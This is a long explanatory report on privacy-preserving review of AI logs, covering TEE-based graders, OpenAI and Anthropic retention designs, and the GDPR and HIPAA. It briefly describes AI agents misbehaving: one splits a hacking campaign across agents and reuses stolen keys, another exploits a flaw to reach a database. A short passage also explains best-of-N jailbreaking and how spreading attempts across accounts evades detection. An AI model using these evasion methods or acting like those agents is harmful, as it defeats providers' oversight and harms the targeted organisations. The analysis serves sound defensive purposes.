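Gemma 3 4B is far smaller than the GPT-5 Thinking model that OpenAI used to grade ChatGPT's replies. Tandon reports that speed and memory become serious problems for models with more than 20 billion parameters. The main reason, given in *SpliTEE* (2026), is that current TEEs mostly run on CPUs, which run language models much more slowly than graphics processors (GPUs) do.

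The clinic vendor might be able to tolerate a slow judge, since one machine taking a minute per letter on a CPU could grade 10,000 letters in a week. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because a small model that can tell a reminder from a business meeting may not be able to compare nine drugs across a two-page letter.

One solution is a GPU with its own TEE, such as Nvidia's H100, which Cheu and colleagues planned to use together with Intel's TEE technology. But this setup has its own weaknesses. In the TEE.fail work, the attackers passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own.

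Other researchers have proposed splitting the work, as *SpliTEE* explains. The TEE sends the slow part, multiplying large matrices, to an ordinary GPU, but first hides the data by adding random numbers to it. If *x* is the private data, *r* the random numbers and *W* the model's weights, the GPU calculates

(x + r)W = xW + rW

and the TEE subtracts *rW* to get the answer it needs. The GPU never sees *x* itself. The TEE still has to do the remaining steps and work out *rW*, ideally in advance.

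Purely mathematical methods would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and it can already handle some simple tasks. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks. A company could also attach to each grade a mathematical proof that a particular model produced it, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that this slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

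#### Private AI Compute and Anthropic's design

Google already runs large models on private data in another system. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips (TPUs) to answer requests too demanding for a phone. The service discards the user's data when the session ends. The document doesn't describe grading. Google collects usage statistics for the service through confidential federated analytics, the technique behind Provably Private Insights.

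Tandon suggests using these TPUs for larger judges in future. That would probably improve the grades but weaken the proof. AMD, a separate company, currently makes the chips that verify Google's software. Google designs the TPUs itself, so users would have to trust the same company to build the hardware, run it and not read the logs.

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper is a design guide for running AI models in TEEs. It covers how to protect both the customer's text and the model's weights, but it doesn't describe a working Anthropic service or the grading of logs. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents it as joint research. According to the guide, data owners who can verify the program that reads their data have to trust only the company that provides the hardware, while those who can't must also trust the company behind the model. A clinic would have to trust both companies if the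 vendor kept its grading software secret.

### Who has checked?

Each phone checks the public log before it uploads a transcript, but Google wrote the software that does the checking. For independent confirmation, someone outside Google has to compile the published code, compare the fingerprints and read the code for flaws.

Google has made this possible. Phones keep records of the attestations they have verified, and the project's public code repository, Google Parfait's *Confidential Federated Compute*, links to instructions for matching those records to the source code. The repository's build instructions still describe a verifiable link between program and source as an "eventual goal", but Cheu and colleagues write that anyone can already reproduce the programs. The instructions may be out of date. Lagzdin and Ramage encourage outsiders to verify Google's claims, but they don't name anyone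 who has done so, and neither do Cheu and colleagues or Tandon.

The closest thing to an outside check is the security firm NCC Group's audit of Private AI Compute. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, including 15 on the public summary. They examined a communication library from Project Oak, the open-source project that also supplies the attestation software for Provably Private Insights. But Private AI Compute is a different system from Provably Private Insights, and the consultants didn't examine the AMD-based platform, so the audit provides little evidence about whether Recorder's transcripts are safe.

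The auditors, Anderson and colleagues, found that Private AI Compute gives users strong protection against rogue employees, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose users' data. For example, Google could make its central authorisation system approve a modified server that copied everything elsewhere. The auditors considered some power of this kind unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware that processes the text can always add a way to extract it.

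With Provably Private Insights, Google would find it harder to do this unnoticed, because the phone requires the policy listing the permitted programs to be in the public log. Google could publish a policy that allowed a leaky program, or update the phone's software to skip the check, but either change would leave evidence for outsiders to find. Someone would have to check every new release, since any of them could introduce a problem. If the clinic vendor built such a system, its twelve village and town practices wouldn't compile the software every month to check it, but they could jointly pay a security firm to do so.

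### Fixing a rubric without seeing its mistakes

The features that keep the engineer out also make the judge hard to repair. If the vendor's judge suddenly flags 5% of summaries, the engineer can't pause the program, look at a flagged letter or print the model's reasoning.

Google faced a simpler version of this problem. To add the right amount of noise, its system has to cap how much one upload can contribute to the totals, and a badly chosen cap makes the results inaccurate. Analysts would normally choose the cap by looking at the data. Here they can't, and Cheu and colleagues say that finding or generating similar data is also difficult. Their system sets the cap automatically from a random portion of the uploads, which it then leaves out of the final count.

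Even that setting could leak a secret. Cheu and colleagues imagine that Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". The system sets the cap at the 83rd percentile of the number of groups per upload. An attacker adds 82 fake uploads that belong to one group and 17 that belong to two. Alice's upload is now the 83rd of 100, so the cap is 1 if hers is only in "normal" and 2 if it is also in "embarrassing". Google therefore also adds noise when it chooses the cap.

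There is no comparable automatic method for rubrics, but the vendor can run some of the checks from earlier sections inside the TEE without any of its staff seeing a letter. The program could plant wrong doses in temporary copies of the summaries and release only a noisy count of how many the judge caught. A doctor could also mark a summary as right or wrong on the clinic's own computer, which would encrypt the verdict and upload it with the letter. The TEE would compare the doctor's verdict with the judge's and release only noisy totals.

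The vendor would have to plan these checks in advance. In Cheu and colleagues' example policy, each upload may contribute to only one result, so an engineer who thought of a better rubric on Tuesday couldn't apply it to Monday's letters. To compare an old rubric with a new one, the program should run both on each letter in the same pass. It could also record whether the letter was typed or scanned and which kind of error the judge reported. This detail requires no extra noise as long as each letter falls into only one cell of the table.

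A table like this can show that most of the new flags come from scanned letters, but it can only include explanations the vendor thought of beforehand. If one hospital has started printing a ward number beside each drug, and the judge treats it as a dose, the engineer will see a jump in "wrong amount" flags but won't know why until someone at a clinic reads one of the letters.

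## Who holds the logs and sees the warnings when the customer is a business?

The doctors at a clinic may read their own patients' letters, so the vendor could leave the logs with them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began offering their business customers a similar arrangement. The clinic's vendor is probably one of those customers, since it is unlikely to have trained its own language model. It would send each letter to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would then also have Mrs Okafor's letter and have to decide whether to keep it.

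OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it normally keeps records of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The records may include prompts, replies and the labels that its classifiers gave them. Approved customers can have zero data retention (ZDR) instead, but OpenAI still keeps any image that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers, to enforce its rules.

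### Why some misuse shows only across conversations

Under ZDR, checking each request separately catches someone who asks outright for help breaking into a bank, but may miss someone who splits the job into innocent-looking parts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Many security staff ask each of these questions for their work. The two together are more suspicious, but a provider that has discarded the first can't compare it with the second.

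Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If a filter stops 99.5% of the variations and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). Real variations resemble each other, so the true chance is probably lower, but a filter that works well on single requests can still be easy to get past with repeated attempts.

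The provider may be able to notice this attack without the text, because an account with 499 refusals in an afternoon stands out even in a log of only the filter's verdicts. But if the attacker spreads the attempts over 100 accounts, each has only about five refusals, and the provider would have to see that the wording was nearly identical. Houze's example leaves even less of a trace, because a filter would probably have allowed both questions.

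The dispute is mostly about how much a provider has to retain. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining something. Labels take up less space than text and reveal less, but someone has to choose them in advance, and a new kind of attack may not fit any of them.

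In September, Anthropic documented an attack of this kind on roughly 50 organisations, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). An AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

### From 30-day retention to customer-held logs

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ZDR for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers using them had to accept 30 days' retention, whether they bought access from Anthropic or through a cloud company. Anthropic said its staff couldn't read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as when software flagged a conversation, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic could keep flagged conversations for longer, up to two years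 according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

OpenAI already kept business traffic for thirty days by default, so the rule was strict only by comparison with ZDR. But customers with ZDR generally had a reason for it. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, didn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private test questions. For a regulated company, letting Anthropic store its data could mean notifying its own customers and rewriting contracts. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests.

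OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which moves the stored conversations into the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic said it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic had called retention essential weeks earlier, but it was evidently willing to do without it for these customers for a few months.

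Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta on 24 November. Eligible organisations can use it on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud. Anthropic had also promised support for Microsoft Foundry but had not yet added it.

OpenAI had planned to start rolling out PSP in September and to publish a technical white paper. By late November, its developer documentation listed two forms of PSP and referred customers to the white paper for details. The customer stores the text under "ZDR with Private Safety Processing", while OpenAI stores it in encrypted logs under "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", formerly called "Eyes Off". The documentation shows that OpenAI now offers both, but not how many customers use them.

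The table compares the designs, based mainly on the companies' own descriptions and Pogorelec's account of the EFS beta.

| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | EFS | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sold the access | The customer | The customer | OpenAI |
| Who holds the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer | The customer, according to the August preview |
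| Whose software reads it? | Anthropic's | Anthropic's, though Amazon or Google may run it | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| What comes out? | Flagged conversations | A "Safety Case" without prompts or replies | An alert | An alert |
| Who receives it? | Anthropic's approved reviewers | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only category and severity | The same |
| When may the provider's staff read the text? | In limited cases, such as after a flag | Never, with fully automated review | If the customer shares it, or for suspected child abuse images | If the law requires it, or for suspected child abuse images |

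Some of these protections depend on settings. When Anthropic announced EFS, each customer had to choose which of three separate options to turn on: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A bank that moved its logs into its own account but forgot to turn on fully automated review might wrongly assume that it had ruled out human review by Anthropic.

The entry on keys for Private Retention is also less certain than the others. OpenAI wrote in August that customers would control the keys to text stored on its servers and that its staff would have no copy. The November documentation describes the logs as encrypted but doesn't mention the customer's keys. The white paper may settle the point, so a customer should check it before signing.

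#### When OpenAI can withdraw zero retention

A customer with ZDR may lose it. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after notifying them in writing. It can then move those customers to Private Retention or, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, to Safety Retention. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

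This power is sensible when a customer seems to be planning an attack. But it means the clinic vendor can't truthfully tell its clinics that nobody at OpenAI will ever read a letter. It can say that nobody is allowed to read one under the current arrangement, and that it will pass on any notice of a change.

Private Retention doesn't necessarily keep everything either. OpenAI may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests. A smaller sample is better for privacy but makes patterns harder to find. If OpenAI kept one request in ten, it would have both questions in Houze's example only about 1% of the time. It would still have about 50 of the 500 variations in a best-of-N attack, which should be plenty to reveal the pattern.

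### The provider's software still reads the text

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is different from "our systems can't see it". Wherever the conversations are stored, the provider's software has to decrypt and read them to look for an attack, and the model has to read them to answer the customer. If the clinic vendor used EFS, each letter would still pass through a computer belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company before a copy reached the vendor's storage. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic says that neither it nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. The customer can't confirm this by checking its own storage.

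A customer who holds the encryption keys has more control than one who relies on a promise, but the software can still read the text. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* covers a separate product that lets customers manage their own keys, and it shows how such arrangements tend to work. OpenAI needs permission to encrypt and decrypt with the customer's key. The customer could normally withdraw that permission and make the stored text unreadable, but would presumably lose the service that depended on it. PSP may handle keys differently, but its software also needs some way to read the text.

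EFS customers can also log every access to their storage. Such a log could show the clinic vendor that Anthropic's software opened a file at 10:02, but not what the software then did with the contents or whether last night's update had changed what it sends out. Running the software in a trusted execution environment could help with this, within the limits of the hardware. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discusses encryption and attestation as ways to give stronger guarantees than a policy can. He names software updates, appeals and incidents among the problems that such designs still face.

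Gogia also thinks verification is the hard part, and he considers the design itself entirely workable. As of late August, neither company had published an independent audit or disclosed exactly what it counts as unsafe. The lack of an exact definition matters to a customer like the clinic vendor, whose letters may well discuss lethal doses and dangerous infections.

Storing the text with the customer also protects less than deleting it. In 2025, a court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Under EFS or PSP, a copy exists for a while, so someone could steal it or a court might order someone to hand it over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether a lawsuit against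 the provider could reach logs on a customer's servers.

It isn't clear how long the copy has to exist. The same article predicted that Anthropic would keep its 30-day requirement, while The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers can apply their own retention policies. Anthropic describes a "rolling window" of traffic, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the company hasn't said how long the window is. A short window would be better for patients' privacy, but an attacker could avoid detection by waiting between steps. If the software compared only the last seven days of traffic, someone who left eight days between steps would look harmless each time.

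### Who acts on a warning?

Under EFS, warnings go to the customer's own security team, which works well if the customer is the victim. Suppose someone steals a key that a bank's software uses to reach Claude. The thief's requests may look ordinary individually, but the bank knows which of its systems should use that key, and it can cancel the key within minutes. The bank's staff may also have permission to read documents that Anthropic's reviewers should not see, such as privileged legal advice.

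The arrangement also makes sense when an AI agent goes beyond what its user wanted, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. The customer can tell whether anyone authorised this, while Anthropic would often have to ask.

Sending warnings to the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. A company set up as a front for hackers would receive the warning about its own hacking and could learn from it what to change. A real company whose managers approved the misuse might just close the case. Anthropic doesn't describe any duty for the customer to act on a flag or report back.

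Anthropic has other defences. It decides which organisations are eligible, so a newly created front company may not get in. The older safeguards still check each request separately, and Anthropic keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, which could reveal an account with an unusual number of refusals. But these defences are weakest against attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, which are the reason for EFS.

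OpenAI's design handles this case better, because OpenAI also learns the category and severity of each alert and can decide whether to suspend the account, though it would have to do so without seeing the text. An alert marked "cyber, high severity" could come from a criminal or from a security company testing a client's network with permission. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant conversations, but if they contain privileged or secret material, an honest company may have to either disclose it or lose the service.

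A business customer may also have no one watching when an alert arrives. Help Net Security tells security managers at regulated companies that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty all night, but the clinic vendor may have one engineer who looks at alerts on Monday morning, and someone with a stolen key can do a lot of damage over a weekend.

#### How the provider learns about false alarms

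When Anthropic's own reviewers read flagged conversations, they could find out which flags were wrong. Under EFS, customers learn whether their alerts were justified, but Anthropic doesn't unless customers tell it. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use the conversations to train its classifiers either, so it can't directly train them on the cases they misjudged.

Customer complaints would be a poor measure of the software's accuracy. Suppose it sends 200 alerts and customers dispute 12. The other 188 may have been correct, or customers may not have opened them. OpenAI has a similar problem with appeals, since a customer is more likely to appeal after losing access than after a minor alert. Appeals also don't reveal attacks that the software missed.

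A better way would be for customers to mark each alert "real", "false" or "not investigated" and return only that answer and the alert's category, without revealing any text. This would still rely on the customer's honesty, but a bank has little reason to lie about a stolen key. To find out how many attacks the software misses, the provider could run simulated ones through test accounts, spreading the requests over days and mixing them with ordinary work. But simulated attacks, like planted wrong doses, may be easier to catch than real ones.

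### Who investigates when the customer has customers?

EFS and PSP are awkward for the clinic vendor because it sits between the provider and the clinics. If the vendor stores the conversations in its own cloud account, it creates a new collection of patients' letters, which it may have promised not to keep. A Safety Case contains no prompts or replies, so someone has to open the letters to investigate it, and the vendor's staff are not allowed to read them.

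Each clinic could instead own the storage. A doctor or the clinic's manager would investigate alerts, but would need the vendor's help to understand one about, say, a leaked key. Anthropic says it is working on support for products that other companies build for eligible customers. Some vendors have welcomed the idea. Stripe, the payments company, expects to keep its conversation logs in its own Amazon account under its own access rules. Unlike the clinic vendor, it can let its security staff read them.

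Software vendors already make promises to their customers that depend on the provider's promises to them. Sunil Agrawal, the security chief of Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching a company's documents, says in a statement published by OpenAI that ZDR and the commitment not to train on customers' data give Glean the confidence to build on OpenAI's models. Those commitments cover where the text goes, but a vendor must still find out whether its product's answers are right. Neither EFS nor PSP will help with that, because they detect misuse. For example, a summary that changes a weekly dose of methotrexate to a daily one could kill a patient without triggering an alert.

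### Grading answers in the customer's own storage

The vendor could write a small grading program for each clinic to run in its own cloud account, where the clinic would also keep the letters and summaries. The program would send each letter and its summary to a language model, save the model's verdict beside them, and send the vendor a monthly count of letters graded and wrong doses flagged.

The clinic could check this more easily than a protected computer in someone else's building. Its administrator could block all the program's connections except those to the model and the vendor. The monthly report would be a few readable numbers, so someone at the clinic could look at it before it went out. A count of one wrong dose could still identify the village patient, so the smallest practices should have another clinic or a regional health body combine their counts before they report them.

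Unless the model runs inside the clinic's account too, a letter still leaves the clinic each time the judge grades it. Each grading request is a new request to the provider, which may log it like any other. The clinic or the vendor would therefore need ZDR for the judge as well as for the assistant. This limits which tools they can use. According to OpenAI's documentation, ordinary text requests are eligible for ZDR, but its services for running evaluations and processing requests in bulk are not. The program would have to send the letters one at a time through the ordinary service, although the other two look better suited to the job.

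When many requests begin with the same text, such as a rubric, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate calculations for that text for up to 24 hours on the machine that processed it, to avoid repeating the work. It also scans images for child abuse material, even under ZDR. If the scanner wrongly flagged a photograph of a child's rash in a hospital letter, OpenAI would keep the picture for a person to review. The judge doesn't need photographs to compare doses, so the vendor's program should remove them before grading.

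Running twelve copies of the judge is also more trouble than running one. If eleven clinics install a new version in March and the twelfth forgets, the twelfth may appear to have twice as many wrong doses only because the old version raises more false alarms. Each report should therefore include the versions of the program, model and rubric. The vendor also can't quickly test a new rubric on every clinic's old letters, because each clinic has to agree to the extra run and perhaps pay for it.

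An advantage of running the judge at the customer's site is that some people there are allowed to read the logs it grades. A doctor can check the flags, and the program can add the results to its monthly report. If the judge has started mistaking ward numbers for doses, the doctor can tell the vendor without mentioning any patient.

The doctor can also correct the dose. A vendor that receives only totals may learn that about 100 summaries in 100,000 were wrong without being able to warn any of the patients. With the error rates assumed earlier, a clinic that receives 1,000 letters a month would get about eleven flags, one of them for a real mistake. A doctor might read those eleven letters in half an hour.

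## What do law and consent require when only software reads the logs?

A doctor who checks the flagged letters reads eleven out of a thousand. Only software grades the other 989. The question of whether those patients lose any privacy predates chatbots.

### Is being read by a machine a loss of privacy?

In December 2005, President George W. Bush admitted that he had ordered the National Security Agency to listen in on some communications between the United States and abroad without court orders. Richard Posner, a federal judge, defended such programmes in *The Washington Post*. Outside the Beltway's *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* quotes his central claim, that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Posner argued that a computer isn't sentient and that, by sifting the messages first, it keeps most of them away from intelligence officers. But in a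 later article, which Young (2006) quotes, he wrote that the surveillance law would limit an officer who wanted to read a conversation the program had picked out.

Posner seems right about one kind of harm. Mrs Okafor might hate a stranger reading about her illness, but a program that outputs "0" and discards the letter doesn't expose her to that. People also fear what may follow from being overheard. In *Privacy, Computers, and Consequences (Computers vs. Humans Part 2)*, Stanley (2012) argues that these consequences are what matter, and that computers can increasingly cause them. If the vendor's software suspends a doctor's account because of a judge's label, the doctor is locked out whether or not anyone read the messages. The law professor Daniel Solove, in a reply to Posner now on the TeachPrivacy blog, adds that mass collection gives the collector power that it may abuse, and may make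 people afraid to speak freely.

Machine reading also makes later human reading easier. Sensitive conversations are somewhat protected when they are hard to find among a million unlabelled ones. Once a judge has labelled 300 conversations "self-harm", anyone with access to the labels can go straight to them.

Another defence of machine reading was that computers don't know what they read. In an earlier ACLU post, Stanley quotes the commentator Heather MacDonald, who wrote that an airline screening computer "has no idea what those zeros and ones represent". This is much less reassuring when the judge is a language model that can tell whether a dose is wrong or only worded differently.

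Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, replied to Posner that a machine breaches privacy if it understands what it analyses, and that otherwise a person has to complete the analysis, which also breaches privacy. The claim that a person has to step in suited counter-terrorism, where someone has to examine each suspect. It doesn't suit the vendor's monthly count, because nobody needs to open Mrs Okafor's letter to learn that 40 summaries in 10,000 were wrong. The claim about machines that understand applies here only if language models understand anything, which philosophers dispute. Müller also argued, more usefully for this case, that a customer who lets a phone company store call records for billing hasn't agreed to any other analysis of them.

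The legal scholar Matthew Tokson accepted Posner's premise that people lose no privacy when their information reaches only automated systems, but used it to argue for more protection from the government. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the state, but under the "third-party doctrine" people lose that protection for information they voluntarily disclose to someone else, which online could be almost everything. Tokson argued in *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that people should keep the protection if only automated systems receive the information. On this view, a company that keeps its staff out of the logs also strengthens its users' case against a police search.

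The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine on other grounds. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police had used location records from Google to identify a bank robber. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the court ruled 6–3 in June that people keep their expectation of privacy in such records even after opting in to Google's location history. Justice Kagan wrote that users don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The same reasoning might cover chatbot conversations, but the case was about location records.

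### What European law asks of the grader

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any operation on personal data, automated or not, so it doesn't make Posner's distinction. A judge model that reads Mrs Okafor's letter and outputs "0" has processed her data. This processing requires a lawful basis, such as her consent or a "legitimate interest" that her own interests don't override. An organisation that collected data for one purpose also can't freely use it for an incompatible one.

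Health data is "special category" data, which needs an additional exemption, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exemptions. This affects general chatbots too, because people tell them about their illnesses, religion and sex lives. A footnote in *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, cites a court ruling on datasets that contain some special-category data. If the company can't process the parts separately, the stricter rules apply to the whole dataset. A chatbot company can hardly separate the medical conversations without first having software read them.

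The person who types a message can consent only for themselves. A doctor who complains about Mrs Okafor's missing blood test can't consent for her, and a ChatGPT user who asks for advice about a friend's drinking can't consent for the friend. Consent to automated grading also doesn't cover a contractor reading the same text.

#### Whose purpose does the grading serve?

The clinic decides why and how to process its letters, which makes it the "controller". The vendor acts on the clinic's behalf, which makes it a "processor". The vendor is still working for the clinic if the clinic asks it to check its summaries for wrong doses. The European Data Protection Board presumes that turning data into anonymous results has the same lawful basis as the earlier processing if both are part of the same activity and the controller has the same purpose.

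If the vendor grades the letters to improve a product that it sells to others, it becomes a controller for that grading because it is pursuing its own purpose. It then needs its own lawful basis and its own exemption for health data, and the clinic needs a basis for letting it use the letters. Whether a grading is lawful could therefore depend on its purpose, even if the program, rubric and letter are the same. Many real gradings serve both the clinic and the vendor's product, since a fix for one clinic's errors usually helps the rest. The contract should at least specify which gradings are part of the service.

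Removing the names first doesn't necessarily avoid these duties. The EU's highest court considered a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte under codes instead of names. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings:

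- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Coded data may be personal for the organisation that can decode it without being personal for everyone who receives it.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the organisation collects it, even if the recipient won't be able to identify anyone.

The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) points out that the relevant definitions and duties are identical in the GDPR.

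A model provider that grades masked letters on a clinic's behalf is probably still subject to the GDPR, despite the second finding. Under the draft guidelines, whether a processor's data is personal depends on whether the controller can identify the people it describes. The clinic can identify the patients, so the letters remain personal data in the provider's hands as well.

The company must also tell patients and users clearly that it will process their data to produce anonymous results. The Board warns against calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify the people in it. AI companies often use "de-identified" for conversations that have only had their obvious identifiers removed. Anthropic's notice to users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, is fairly specific and discloses that the results of safety runs can be linked to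 accounts.

### When a result stops being personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so it matters a great deal whether a count or a cluster qualifies. The chance of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but it has to be insignificant in practice. The draft guidelines offer three criteria:

| Criterion | What must not be possible | How the vendor's results could fail |
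|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Finding a combination of values that belongs to only one person | A table with one row per letter shows a rare drug at a small clinic |
| No Linkage | Matching a record to other data about the same person | Someone matches that row to a pharmacy's records |
| No Inference | Learning something specific and meaningful about one person | A count shows one wrong dose of a drug that only one villager takes |

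Results that pass all three tests are anonymous. If they fail one, the company has to investigate further and may still conclude that nobody could realistically be identified.

Totals can also reveal personal data. In one of the Board's examples, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, and an internal report gives the total for all but one of them. Anyone with both figures can work out the last engineer's salary. In another, a manager learns that everyone on the team answered a survey and nobody scored the company culture above 3 out of 5, which reveals that each of them is critical. By the same logic, a table showing that all 30 patients on a drug received a wrong dose contains personal data about each of them.

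Whether a count is anonymous can depend on who sees it. If only a few employees can open the internal report, the engineers' total may be anonymous for everyone else. The vendor's count for the village practice might be anonymous for a reader in another country but not for the village pharmacist. The Board lists neighbours, rogue employees and criminals among the people a company may need to consider, and it cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try to re-identify someone. It also doesn't treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one, because the parties can change or ignore a contract.

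The UK's data protection regulator recommends imagining a "motivated intruder", who is reasonably competent but starts without special knowledge. The intruder searches the internet and public records and may ask people questions, but doesn't break into computers. For the village practice, asking local people who takes the drug might be enough. Imperial College's attempt to find a privacy violation in Anthropic's clusters was a more expert version of this test.

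One of the Board's methods closely resembles the comparison behind differential privacy. To find out whether a result reveals something about Mrs Okafor, the company produces the result once with her data and once without. If someone could draw the same conclusion about her from both versions, that conclusion came from general knowledge about other people and doesn't count against the result. A company that uses differential privacy still has to decide what value of ε makes the risk insignificant.

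These guidelines may change. The consultation on them closed on 30 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz noted in July that EU negotiations might also change the definition of personal data (*Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data*, 2026).

### Health data and wiretap claims in the United States

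The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on who holds the data. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers clinics, insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them. It counts analysis of that information as a "use", with no exemption for software. A clinic may use its records to assess the quality of its care without asking each patient, and the vendor may do this for the clinic if their contract allows it. If the vendor sends letters to a model provider for grading, it also needs a suitable contract with the provider, even if the provider promises zero data retention.

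HIPAA generally doesn't let the vendor use identifiable letters to develop its own products, but the contract may let the vendor de-identify them first. The vendor can do this by removing 18 kinds of identifier, as long as it doesn't know of a way to identify someone from what is left. The list includes most locations smaller than a state and all dates more precise than a year, so a table with one row per letter, showing its clinic and month, wouldn't qualify. Alternatively, a statistical expert can certify that the risk of identifying someone is very small.

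HIPAA doesn't protect a patient who asks ChatGPT about her methotrexate on her own account, because OpenAI isn't handling that message for a clinic or insurer. If she lived in the EU, the GDPR would apply whether or not OpenAI was handling the message for one of them.

Other US claims rely on wiretap laws. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned customer service lines alleged that Google had used AI to monitor their calls. According to FBT Gibbons, Google replied that it only provided a software tool to the businesses. Some courts accept this defence under California law unless the provider used the calls for its own purposes. The *Ambriz* court instead asked whether Google was capable of using them that way, and ZwillGen reports that it relied on Google's terms, which allowed some use of the data. The case could therefore proceed without evidence that Google had used any of the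 data.

A federal court ruled the other way in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), a case over calls from dental patients. It decided that AI analysis of the calls fell within an exception for the ordinary course of a phone company's business. According to Inside Class Actions, the court considered the analysis part of the service and said that using call data to refine the AI was "at minimum incidental" to it.

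The capability test may not last. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that a recent appeals court ruling, *Popa*, makes it harder to sue over data that a company could misuse but hasn't. But *Popa* concerned routine tracking that collected nothing embarrassing or otherwise private, and a hospital letter is plainly private. Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Suits Under California Wiretap Law Stand on Shaky Ground* (2026) describes judges as "all over the map" on whether the California law fits online privacy claims.

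Grading a stored letter a month later looks less like wiretapping than analysing a live call does. But a vendor that reserves the right to train on its customers' data takes on a legal risk in California, even if it never does so. Giving up that right in the contract would be safer.

### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read some ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors could see whole conversations, some with sensitive personal details. The documents show that they were training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

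The contractors didn't see usernames, but above a prompt they could see a summary of ChatGPT's memories of the user, which sometimes included past uses and where the person might live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI said that its Privacy Filter model removed personal information first, but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through. This is unsurprising, since the filter doesn't target occupations or illnesses, and a memory summary gathers such facts in one place.

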